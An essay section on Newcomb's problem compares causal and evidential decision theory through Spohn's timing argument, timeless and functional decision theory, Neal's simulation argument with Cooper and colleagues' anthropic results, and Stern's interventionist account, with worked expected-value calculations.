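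Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who tell the story about Cassandra and the philosophy student in *The philosopher's paradox*, consider Spohn's reasoning the closest to their own. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the ball's flight. But a golfer who plans to stop her arms at impact will hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. Similarly, they argue, a rational player's interview with the predictor and her later choice form a single process, and she can't plan to do one part well and abandon the rest.

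The obvious reply is that a player in front of the boxes can still reconsider. If she can, taking the boxes is a new decision, which cannot affect the earlier interview. Likewise, a golfer who could stop her arms after a perfect strike would lose nothing by stopping. The analogy shows that it is better to be the kind of player who follows through, but two-boxers can agree with that and still take both boxes.

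So Spohn's argument works for an agent that believes its earlier decision settles what it will take. The game show's contestants, who could know the rules before Cassandra interviews them, can believe this more easily than someone who first hears of the game after the forecast. An agent with this belief can follow CDT unchanged and take one box. It differs from a causal agent that takes both boxes in its belief about when it makes its choice and what that choice consists of.

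The other route, which doesn't depend on timing, starts from the idea that a deterministic decision procedure has a definite output for a given input, much as a sum has a definite answer. If the predictor works out that output, the forecast and the act both depend on the same logical fact. In *Good and Real*, the philosopher Gary Drescher defends one-boxing by comparing it to crossing a street in a deterministic world. An agent that crosses only when it concludes that crossing is safe will tend to cross empty streets, although its decision doesn't remove any cars. Drescher concludes that a choice can be worth making because of something it doesn't cause.

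Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory builds this idea into a causal model. As the AI Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* explains, the model includes a proposition about whether the agent's algorithm outputs "one-box" or "two-box", and this affects both the prediction and the act. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended a successor, functional decision theory, as did Benjamin Levinstein and Soares later.

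Adding the logical fact to the graph doesn't by itself change what a causal agent does. The fact lies upstream of the act, so intervening on the act deletes the arrow between them, and D_C is still 0. To get 0.98, the agent has to evaluate what would follow if the logical fact were different. The Alignment Forum page therefore states a new rule, which is to decide as though one were choosing the output of one's algorithm. A causal agent could get the same result by believing that its physical act causes the logical fact, but that would be an odd belief about a fact of logic.

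Both proposals move the intervention from the act to something earlier in the graph, but Spohn presents his as CDT and Yudkowsky presents his as an alternative. One reason to classify them differently is that a decision is an event in the agent's life, which CDT can treat as an act, while an algorithm's output is not an event and has no cause. This distinction is weak, though, because it assumes that an agent's view of what it is choosing is part of its beliefs rather than its decision rule.

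Craig's case for one-boxing is also borderline. He takes the predictor to be God, who knows every true proposition, including those about what people will freely do. A person's choice makes the proposition about it true, and Craig calls this relation semantic, not causal. His player denies that she causes God's belief but accepts that if she took both boxes, God would have foreseen it. Her D_C is 0 on Lewis's version of CDT, which uses only causal dependence, and 1 on a version that uses conditionals and allows this one. The main formulations of CDT agree only if the conditionals have a causal reading, and this one doesn't. Whether she is a causal agent therefore depends on which conditionals the rule allows.

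### Whether the problem rules these beliefs out

James Joyce objects that players who think they can influence the prediction, as these causal agents do, aren't facing Newcomb's problem. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) reports that his definition of the problem requires the player to believe her choice will not affect the prediction.

Price calls this a matter of terminology. Whatever we call the situation, we can still ask what CDT recommends to someone in it. Price and Liu add that causal decision theorists aren't entitled to assume that causation works normally in an example that strains our ordinary idea of it so much. This second reply is more contentious, since people often stipulate strange things in thought experiments.

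Joyce seems right about what the puzzle is meant to test, and the arithmetic doesn't contradict him. But his condition concerns what the player believes, and an author can guarantee that only for an imaginary player. Someone who reads that the contents are already fixed may still think there is a small chance that they depend on what she does. If she is 99.8% sure that they don't, she could sincerely say that she accepts the description. Her q would be 0.002 and her D_C 0.00196, so as a causal agent she would take one box and forgo the extra $1,000. The stipulation determines what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, but an observer can't infer from it which rule she followed.

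### News from the future

Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that a causal agent could reasonably decide to take both boxes even if she is certain that her choice affects the prediction. In their example, the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the player takes. A player who decides on both can get the million only by a fluke, such as a last-minute accident that leaves her with just the opaque box. They argue that her decision is still reasonable because, if the million is there, she has at least tried for the extra thousand, and if it isn't, she has avoided going home with nothing. They accept that a causal agent could also reasonably take one box.

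Lewis's formula seems to favor deciding on one box. Let e be the probability that a player who decides on both boxes ends up with only one. Deciding on both is then worth (1 − e)T + eM, and deciding on one is worth M. Deciding on one is therefore worth (1 − e)(M − T) more, which is positive unless e is 1. If M is $1,000,000, T is $1,000 and e is 0.01, the player expects $10,990 from deciding on both and $1,000,000 from deciding on one. She is supposed to be certain that the contents depend on what she takes, which conflicts with the argument for trying for both, since that argument treats the contents as fixed while she decides.

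Bourne and Caddick Bourne are more persuasive about a case of Nikk Effingham's. You travel back in time to an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find. A newspaper from the following day reports that someone with one thumb found a statue you badly want. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks that even a causal agent should cut off a thumb.

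Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that if you find the statue, losing a thumb may help to explain the newspaper's report, but it doesn't help you find the statue. In Newcomb's problem the forecast determines what goes in the box, so influencing the forecast is enough to influence the contents. The newspaper report has no such effect on where the statue is. A causal agent can therefore believe that its choice affects a prediction and still have a D_C of 0 for the thing it wants.

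In an example of Price's, the player learns of a correlation but of no mechanism. God offers you a transparent box containing £1,000 and an opaque box that will contain £1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Satan, who has a crystal ball, tells you that in future cases the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take one box and heads 99% of the time when they take both. Your D_E is then 0.98. If you think your choice can't affect the coin, your D_C is 0.

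Price thinks that you should take one box, and that a causal agent should regard the coin as depending on the choice. Bourne and Caddick Bourne answer that a causal agent can consistently stick to the known chances and take both, even though it will look absurd when it goes home with £1,000 after Satan's tip. They leave open the separate question of what evidence should persuade someone that causation runs backward. A causal agent that took the tip as such evidence would have a high q and take one box, while another that took it as evidence of a mere correlation would take both. An observer who knew only what the two agents had heard couldn't tell which of them, if either, had departed from CDT.

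## Causal agents who take one box because they may be the predictor's simulation

A causal agent can take one box while accepting that nothing the real player does will affect the opaque box, if it doubts that it is the real player and thinks it may be the predictor's simulation.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) argues that this doubt follows from the predictor's accuracy. Because any part of a person's memory can affect a hard decision, the predictor would have to measure the player's brain and simulate her thinking in detail to forecast such decisions almost without error. If functionalism is right that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, this simulation would be conscious and have the player's thoughts. Someone pondering the boxes therefore couldn't tell whether she was the player or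 the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

According to Neal, he first wrote up the idea about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently in a November 2005 blog post. Lewis had come close in 1979 when he described a predictor that makes an atom-for-atom replica of him and watches what it takes, but, as Neal later pointed out, he didn't consider that he might be the replica.

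The argument also weakens one of Nozick's reasons for taking both boxes, that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise doing so. If the player is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who did exist and understood the situation would advise taking one box.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, distinguish this approach from proposals like Spohn's and Yudkowsky's, in which a single decision influences both the prediction and the physical choice. In this approach, the agent influences only one of the two and doesn't know which.

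### What one-boxing is worth

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box instead of two gains the real player M. If it isn't, taking one box loses T. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

sM − (1 − s)T

At the usual stakes, this comes to $499,500 when s is 0.5. It is positive whenever s is above T/(M + T), or about 0.001.

We can also write the condition as s/(1 − s) > T/M, so the agent's switch point is its odds of being the simulation. Its causal dependence, D_C, is s. The switch point is higher because the agent gives up T only if it is real. At s = 0.5 it takes one box until T reaches M, as an evidential agent would with a perfect predictor.

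The calculation assumes that the simulation cares what the real player receives. The simulation gets nothing, and will probably stop existing soon after it chooses. Stipulating that the agent cares only about money doesn't specify whose money it cares about. If the agent would care only about its own fate when simulated, a simulated choice can't affect anything it values, so it should choose as if it were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

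In his 2026 paper, Neal calls it bizarre for a simulation to be indifferent to the real player's money, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. In 2006 he also suggested that the player might have meant to give the money to charity, which a simulation could want just as much. If the simulation cares only a fraction k as much about the real player's money as the real player does, the condition for taking one box becomes k · s/(1 − s) > T/M. At s = 0.5 and the usual stakes, any k above 0.001 is enough.

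Neal works out what both rules recommend when s is 0.5 and the real and simulated choices match with probability R. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, whatever R is. Under EDT, it is worth $999,000 × R more. When R is close to 1, the advantage under EDT is about twice that under CDT, because an evidential agent also counts its choice as evidence of what its counterpart does. Both advantages fall to zero when the sure sum T equals M, so varying T wouldn't show which rule the agent was following.

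### Halfing and thirding

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The real player exists either way, but the simulation exists only on tails. How likely should the player think it is that she is the simulation?

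This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

"Halfers", including Lewis, say the probability of heads is 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew all along she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. "Thirders", including Elga, say it is 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Neal sides with the thirders, partly because of how Beauty should bet. Suppose that at every awakening she can take a bet that pays $2 on tails and costs $3 on heads. A halfer expects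 to lose 50 cents on each bet, and a thirder expects to gain about 33 cents. If Beauty always accepts, she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, for an average profit of 50 cents per experiment.

Applied to the 75% predictor, the two approaches give these results:

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being the real player after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Credence in being the real player after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
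| Credence in being the simulation (s) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Gain from one-boxing at the usual stakes | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| Agent changes over at | T = $333,333 | T = $500,000 |

An evidential agent that trusts this predictor has a D_E of 0.5, so it also switches at $500,000. It switches at the same point as a thirder whenever the predictor runs a simulation with some probability c and otherwise guesses. D_E is then c, and a thirder expects c simulations for every real player, so its odds of being the simulation are also c. A halfer's switch point is c/(2 − c), which is lower unless the predictor always simulates.

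A thirding causal agent therefore makes the same choices as an evidential agent at every T. A halfing causal agent chooses differently when T is, say, $400,000. An observer who sees it take both boxes might conclude that it gives the simulation argument no weight, though its credence in being a simulation is 1/4.

### Why the best policy can count as a causal choice

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. Their standard is the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one the agent would most like to have committed to before the problem began. A policy assigns a probability to each act, so it may involve randomizing. They evaluate each policy evidentially, by its expected utility conditional on the agent following it. A causal agent might not want to make the same commitment. For example, if the predictor had read the player's genes at birth, a causal agent making a commitment as an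 adult would still commit to taking both boxes.

They call any part of the world whose behavior depends on the agent's policy a dependant. A dependence function F describes how the dependant behaves under each policy. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

Simulations can produce some dependence functions exactly. A dependant that runs N simulations sees N independent choices and responds to their pattern. The probability of each pattern is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, so F must be expressible as a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. The same must hold for 1 − F, the probability of the dependant's other act. Cooper and colleagues prove that any F meeting these conditions can arise from some set of simulations.

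The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) doesn't meet them. It gives F(0) = 0 and F(1/2) = 1. But when p = 1/2, there is some chance that every simulation takes the second act, and the dependant would then have to respond as it does when p = 0. So F(1/2) couldn't be 1.

If F is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like, even if they can't reproduce it exactly. The dependant runs a large number of simulations, notes what share took each act, and does what F prescribes for those shares. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies in the approximate problems converge on the best policies in the original.

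If F is differentiable, a finite number of simulations can match its value and slope at the policy the agent expects to follow. The match may be poor for other policies, but CDT's recommendation depends only on what would happen if the agent acted differently this once. The agent then has to regard its policy as evidence of which simulations the dependant runs, but not as a cause. Cooper and colleagues also give a method for differentiable functions that assigns the credences directly, without modeling simulations, and allows exactly the same policies.

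A causal agent with these beliefs can follow the best policy because of how thirding counts instances of the agent. If the agent changes its policy by a small enough amount, each instance has a small chance of acting differently, and the effect on expected utility is the sum of the effects of changing one instance's act while the others stay the same. A causal agent that uses thirding weights each instance by the number of times it expects that instance to occur, so it calculates this sum divided by the expected number of instances. With the 75% predictor, the agent calculates a gain of $332,667 from one-boxing and expects 1.5 instances. Multiplying these gives $499,000, the difference between the $750,000 that one-boxers average and the $251,000 that two-boxers do.

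No small change can improve the best available policy, so an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. This makes the policy "ratifiable". The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for problems with exact copies of the agent, and Cooper and colleagues extend it to looser kinds of dependence.

### Twins and three simulations

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the result with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police have caught identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, robbing a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with her twin or defect by testifying against her. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

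| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with exactly this probability if, at each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

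There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding she has a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating by 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3, but only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore

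(6/7) · 4F(p) · p(1 − p) − (1/7) · 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88, so at either of those probabilities she has no reason to change. Her expected utility before the problem begins is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

The best policy, which cooperates 88% of the time, passes the causal test. The worst policy, which cooperates 36% of the time, also passes, as does always defecting. The theorem therefore shows that a causal agent with the right beliefs could follow the best policy, but it doesn't show that the agent would do so.

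The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The player's credence that she is a simulation is 3/4, and her gain from taking one box is

(3/4) · 2p(1 − p) · M − (1/4) · T

The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one. Neal thinks this is enough to refute the idea that the real and simulated players are a single person who must always choose alike. But the formula is also negative when p is 0. A player who is sure she will take both boxes expects the other simulations to do the same, so her choice can't change the majority. Under CDT she should therefore take both, even though she is 75% confident that she is a simulation. She no longer has this reason to take both if she thinks her chance of taking one box is above about 1 in 6,000.

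An agent's choice also doesn't determine s, its credence in being a simulation. Suppose a predictor runs ten simulations and follows one of them at random. A thirding agent's s is 10/11, but each simulated choice has only a one-in-ten chance of being followed, so the agent switches at T = M, as it would with a single simulation. As Cooper and colleagues note, one can always add a simulation that the dependant ignores. To predict the agent's choice from s, an observer also needs to know how many simulations the agent thinks there are and how much it thinks each one counts.

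### Problems that no such belief can solve

These results require the dependence function to be continuous. Nozick's rule for players who randomize is not, since the predictor fills the box if p is 1 but leaves it empty if p is even slightly lower. No fixed number of simulated choices could reliably distinguish a player who is certain to take one box from every player who is less than certain, because a player's chance of taking both can be too small to show up in that many choices.

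Cooper and colleagues construct a discontinuous problem and prove that no reasonable account of self-locating belief makes its best policy ratifiable. Self-locating belief is belief about which of several indistinguishable agents or moments one is. They call an account reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and treats one's act as making that copy's act more likely, and if it gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. They don't claim that the result holds for every discontinuous problem.

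The results also assume that the instances randomize independently given their policies. Cooper and colleagues show that they can't drop this assumption either. Suppose an agent and its copy settle their choices with the same coin, so they always act alike. They get 1 if both do A, 0 if both do B, and 2 if they differ. Their best policy is therefore to always do A. But whichever of the two it thinks it is, a causal agent holds the other's act fixed, so it expects 2 from switching to B.

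### Statistical predictors and simulators

Neal (2026) argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that could exist today would sort people into categories and use the rate of one-boxing in each. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can raise the first figure and lower the second until both are 77% by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. Nothing in this process resembles the player's thinking, so she has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

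Neal thinks CDT is right about this and argues for it through a series of cases. In the first, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who has the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. Defenders of EDT can agree, because once she notices the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Neal then changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion inclines people toward a decision rule that recommends smoking. The desire is no longer evidence of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice, because abstaining still does nothing to prevent cancer.

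Neal next considers a predictor who makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people do. Either every player finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Nobody can then argue for taking one box on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. Neal regards prediction by category as much the same, except that the player knows less about what links her choice to the forecast.

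Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects the altered lesion case. He argues that if a lesion promotes smoking, it should do so even among people who have never heard of the link with cancer, and the two rules agree about what those people should do. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone knows about the link.

They also disagree about whether to pay for information. If a gene explains both the choice and the forecast, an evidential agent would pay $500 to learn which variant it has, even though it would take both boxes whatever the result. Neal finds this irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent's choice is evidence about the box before the test but not after it, so the agent faces two different problems. Neal's cases show what an evidential agent has to accept, but a committed one could accept it, so the cases don't refute Ahmed's reply.

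But Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts and the room around her, because her choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Her s would then be 0.5, and CDT would recommend taking one box. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer for both kinds of predictor. He adds that the strong intuition for one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong doesn't support EDT over CDT, because both rules recommend it.

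This suggests a way to test why an agent takes one box. If it does so only because it might be the predictor's simulation, it should switch to taking both boxes when it learns that the predictor uses only the categories the agent belongs to, even if the predictor is just as accurate. An evidential agent wouldn't switch if it still thought the stated accuracy applied to it.

Neal makes one exception to the link between simulation and high accuracy. In a variant from Ahmed, the player chooses her boxes and must then bet on whether the forecast was right. Some ways of applying CDT make each option look worse as soon as the player leans toward it. She keeps changing her mind, so her final choice is effectively random. Neal argues that only a detailed simulation could predict such a player even 80% of the time.

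He also briefly considers players that are AI systems running on ordinary digital computers. Simulating such a player requires no exotic technology, since the predictor could copy the system's state and run the copy on a faster machine. If the player's surroundings were also artificial, with no input from the outside world, the forecast would be perfect.

But Neal doesn't assume that an AI should choose as a human should. It is unclear, for example, whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or only one. Either way, the AI would switch to taking both boxes at the same point. If there are two beings, each has an s of 0.5 and takes one box until T reaches M. If there is only one, its choice determines both the forecast and the act, so it compares M with T directly.

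### Whether prediction needs a conscious simulation

In 2006 Neal challenged anyone who takes Newcomb's problem seriously as a paradox to suggest how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. Some fairly ordinary methods would work. Suppose 98% of players have firm views about the problem, and the predictor can learn those views from what the players have written or told their friends. If it guesses about the rest, it will be right 99% of the time. And if a player is a short program that always outputs "one box", the predictor can forecast its choice by reading the program without running it.

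The first answer doesn't fully meet the challenge, because a player who knew her views were on record could work out the forecast before choosing, as the philosophy student on the game show could. To avoid this, the predictor would need to use something that strongly influences the choice but that players can't observe in themselves, such as a gene. Neal considers a single decisive gene unrealistic. He is probably right, but this is a claim about human psychology and doesn't follow from the meaning of prediction.

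Simulation may not be accurate enough either. In 2026 Neal noted that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain. He suspects that an imperfect copy could be conscious and still choose differently from the original for some players.

His argument also depends on functionalism. Someone who believes that a simulation would have no experiences can reason that she is conscious and therefore real. Her s is 0, so Neal agrees that she should treat the predictor like one that uses categories. (An accurate simulation of her would produce the same reasoning and choose both boxes, so she would find the opaque box empty. Her choice is still rational under CDT, since she couldn't have changed the box's contents.) So two causal agents who agree about everything the predictor does could choose differently because they disagree about consciousness.

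At the usual stakes, both claims can be quite doubtful and still change the agent's choice. Suppose an agent sees a 10% chance that the predictor runs a simulation and a 10% chance that such a simulation would be conscious. If these are independent, the chance that a conscious simulation exists is 1%. A thirding agent then switches to taking both boxes when T exceeds 1% of the opaque box's prize, so it takes one box at T = $1,000 and both at T = $100,000.

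A simulation could also be good enough to be conscious but so crude that it notices flaws in its surroundings. Neal points out that it should then take one box, while the real player, who sees no flaws, should take both. The predictor would often be wrong, so an excellent record is evidence against simulations of this kind.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could do without a literal simulation. If it believes that something else will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as a copy of itself and give some credence to being it. This avoids the questions about brains and consciousness, but it requires the agent to overlook evidence that would normally tell it who it is. For example, if Dorothea and Theodora wore shoes of different colors, each could look down and see which twin she was. A causal agent that used this evidence to rule out being the other twin might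 reject the policy it would have liked to commit to, so Cooper and colleagues let agents give credence to being something whose observations differ from their own.

That makes the belief a much weaker explanation of what an agent does. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and they find such beliefs for every problem with differentiable dependence and independent randomizing. If an observer is willing to attribute any of these beliefs to a causal agent, then the agent's following the best policy in such a problem could never count as evidence against CDT.

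## The view that the two rules differ only in beliefs about choice

Anyone who tries to work out an agent's decision rule from its choices assumes that the rule is separate from the agent's beliefs. Meek and Glymour questioned this in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They argued that everyone can use the formula associated with EDT, which ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them. On their account, people who take both boxes apply this formula to a different event from people who take one, because the two groups disagree about whether a decision is an intervention. Two-boxers believe that it is, so that the act is set from outside and its usual causes no longer determine it, while one-boxers believe that it isn't.

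If this view is right, an observer can tell whether an agent follows the evidential or the causal rule just by finding out what the agent believes about its own choosing.

### Conditioning on an intervention

Causal models usually leave some causes out. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the choice might depend on a sudden whim as well as on the agent's disposition. A modeler can safely omit a cause like this if it affects only one variable in the graph. An intervention on the choice is such a cause, and it completely determines the choice.

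```
disposition ───> prediction ───> box
     │
     └─────────> choice <─── intervention
```

The philosopher Reuben Stern works through this graph in his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016). He relies on the Causal Markov Condition, a basic assumption of such models. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. The intervention and the forecast are therefore correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent already knows an effect of the intervention, such as what it will choose. None of these holds in Newcomb's problem, so an agent that learned it was intervening to take one box would learn nothing about the forecast.

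With the original example's 99% accurate predictor, D is therefore 0.98 if the agent conditions on its choice and 0 if it conditions on an intervention. These are the same values as D_E and D_C, but both now come from one formula. An agent that conditions on the intervention takes both boxes.

### When a choice counts as an intervention

Meek and Glymour didn't say whether a player should regard her choice as an intervention. Pearl thinks anyone making a genuine decision should. Stern disagrees and describes predictors that rule out an intervention.

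If the predictor couldn't possibly be wrong, the choice can't have an outside cause, because such a cause could make it differ from the forecast. The player therefore can't be intervening, and Stern thinks she should condition on the act itself and take one box. He says the same about a predictor that is right 95% of the time if its errors are pure chance. In another of his cases, the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, so the errors do have an outside cause, but that cause isn't the player's decision.

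Mackie thought that advice was useless to a player facing an infallible psychologist, because her choice wasn't open. Stern answers with Dummett's reply to Mackie. Dummett said that he might despair at the thought that the psychologist already knew what he would do, but he would still have to decide. A player who doesn't know what she will do, but knows that she will do whatever she decides, still has possibilities to rule out.

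Meek and Glymour's account fails unless this reply succeeds. If nobody could decide without believing that she was intervening, everyone who decides would have that belief, so the belief couldn't explain why some people take one box and others take both.

### Being unsure whether one is intervening

A player who doesn't know why the predictor sometimes fails may be unsure whether she is intervening. Let i be her credence that she is. The natural way to extend Meek and Glymour's view is to do both calculations and average them, with weights of i and 1 − i. If she is intervening, her choice makes no difference to the probability of a full box. If she isn't, it makes a difference of 2r − 1. So

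D = (1 − i)(2r − 1)

and she takes one box when D is greater than T/M.

| Sure sum T | Credence in intervening above which she takes both boxes (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.99898 |
| $100,000 | 0.898 |
| $500,000 | 0.490 |
| $900,000 | 0.082 |

According to Stern, at the usual stakes and with a predictor that is right 95% of the time, the agent has to be more than 899/900 (about 99.89%) sure that she is intervening before she takes both boxes.

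The formula is the same as the one for an evidential agent that doubts the predictor, D_E = c(2r − 1), with 1 − i in place of c. The formulas match because a player who thinks she is intervening thinks that the predictor's record, however good, doesn't apply to her current choice. On Meek and Glymour's account, a causal agent is an evidential agent that believes it is intervening.

That seems doubtful as a description of actual two-boxers. It's hard to believe that the *Scientific American* readers who recommended both boxes were all 99.9% sure that nothing a predictor could detect influenced their choices. Some of them probably doubted the predictor, and others may have reasoned that the contents were already fixed, without considering what caused their own choices.

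One of Stern's examples also shows that i can easily be redundant. Of 100 players, ten can choose independently of all prior causes but don't know it. The predictor is right about the other 90 and about half of the ten, so it is right 95% of the time. A player who considers herself typical has an i of 0.1, and since the predictor is always right about players who aren't intervening, her D is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An evidential agent that had never heard of interventions would get the same answer from the overall hit rate, since 2 × 0.95 − 1 is also 0.9. The hit rate already includes the predictor's failures with players who intervene, so a belief about intervening changes what a player does only if she thinks she is more likely to be intervening than other players are.

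### Different ways of failing to intervene

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that Meek and Glymour's advice isn't general enough and also rejects the simple average, because there is more than one way for an agent to fail to intervene.

His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for her Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. A weird obsession with Halloween leads children to have yellowish skin and gets them ostracized at school.

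```
iron deficiency ─────> fatigue
     │
     └───────────────> yellowish skin
                          ↑
     ┌────────────────────┘
     │
Halloween obsession ─> ostracism
```

Moriah is sure that her iron levels have no influence on what she decides. But she may have the obsession, and it may be influencing her. Suppose that in the general population, yellowish skin raises the probabilities of fatigue and ostracism by 20 percentage points each, and that Moriah's i is 0.7. Under the simple average, she counts 30% of each correlation, so she expects coloring her skin to raise her probability of each outcome by 6 points. The 6 points for fatigue are a mistake, because she knows that her decision is no evidence about her iron levels.

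Stern's replacement ranks acts by the value of intending them:

V(x) = Σ P(K) · V(intend x, K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and chances for its variables. The agent works out what its intention would be evidence of under each hypothesis, then averages the results, weighted by its unconditional credences in the hypotheses. Moriah gives no credence to any graph with an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention, so fatigue drops out of her calculation. In Newcomb's problem, only the disposition could link the intention to the forecast. Stern's formula therefore gives D = (1 − i)(2r − 1) again, and the thresholds in the table don't change.

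Most philosophers reject one consequence of the new rule. When a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the rule gives a person who enjoys smoking some reason to abstain if she thinks the gene may be influencing her intention.

Yet most philosophers agree with the rule about a case from Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and believes that only a psychopath would press it. The agent would like a world without psychopaths but doesn't want to die. If it is intervening and is fairly sure it isn't a psychopath, it should press, but most people think it shouldn't.

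Stern suggests that people assume they are intervening until something makes them question it. Someone tempted to press the button has to ask whether she is a psychopath, which leads her to wonder what pressing would reveal about her. A smoker doesn't need to ask whether she has the gene, because smoking is more pleasant either way. If Stern is right, the same person's i could be near 1 in one problem and near 0 in the next. An observer would then have to measure i separately for each problem, even though an agent's decision rule is supposed to stay the same across problems.

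### A correlation that remains when the agent is certain

If the rules differ only in beliefs about intervening, they should agree about an agent that is certain it is intervening. Stern found that they sometimes disagree. In *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions*, Schwarz gives a clear version of Stern's counterexample.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to smoke. It is certain that its choice will be an intervention and that smoking has no effect on O, a good outcome such as staying free of cancer. The agent is unsure only about the chances, and gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses.

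| | Chance that the agent intervenes to smoke | Chance of O |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under each hypothesis, smoking and O are independent. Before it chooses, the agent's credence in O is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

But an intervention to smoke is nine times as likely under H1 as under H2. On learning that it has intervened to smoke, the agent should raise its credence in H1 from 0.5 to 0.9. Its credence in O is then

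0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If abstaining is the only alternative, the same steps give a credence in O of 0.18 after an intervention to abstain.

The agent makes no mistake in reasoning this way. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, compares it to hearing from two meteorologists, one of whom must be right. One puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and the other puts both at 0.4. You trust them equally, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. The rain is causally unrelated to the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence that the first meteorologist is right, so your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. The Causal Markov Condition constrains what the chances can be, but it doesn't apply to the credences of someone who is unsure which chances are the true ones.

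We can apply the same numbers to Newcomb's problem by letting O be a full box and replacing smoking with taking one box. For an agent that maximizes conditional expected utility, D is now 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so it takes one box if T is below $640,000. An agent that uses Lewis's formula considers each hypothesis separately, finds that its choice makes no difference to whether the box is full under either, and takes both boxes at any T.

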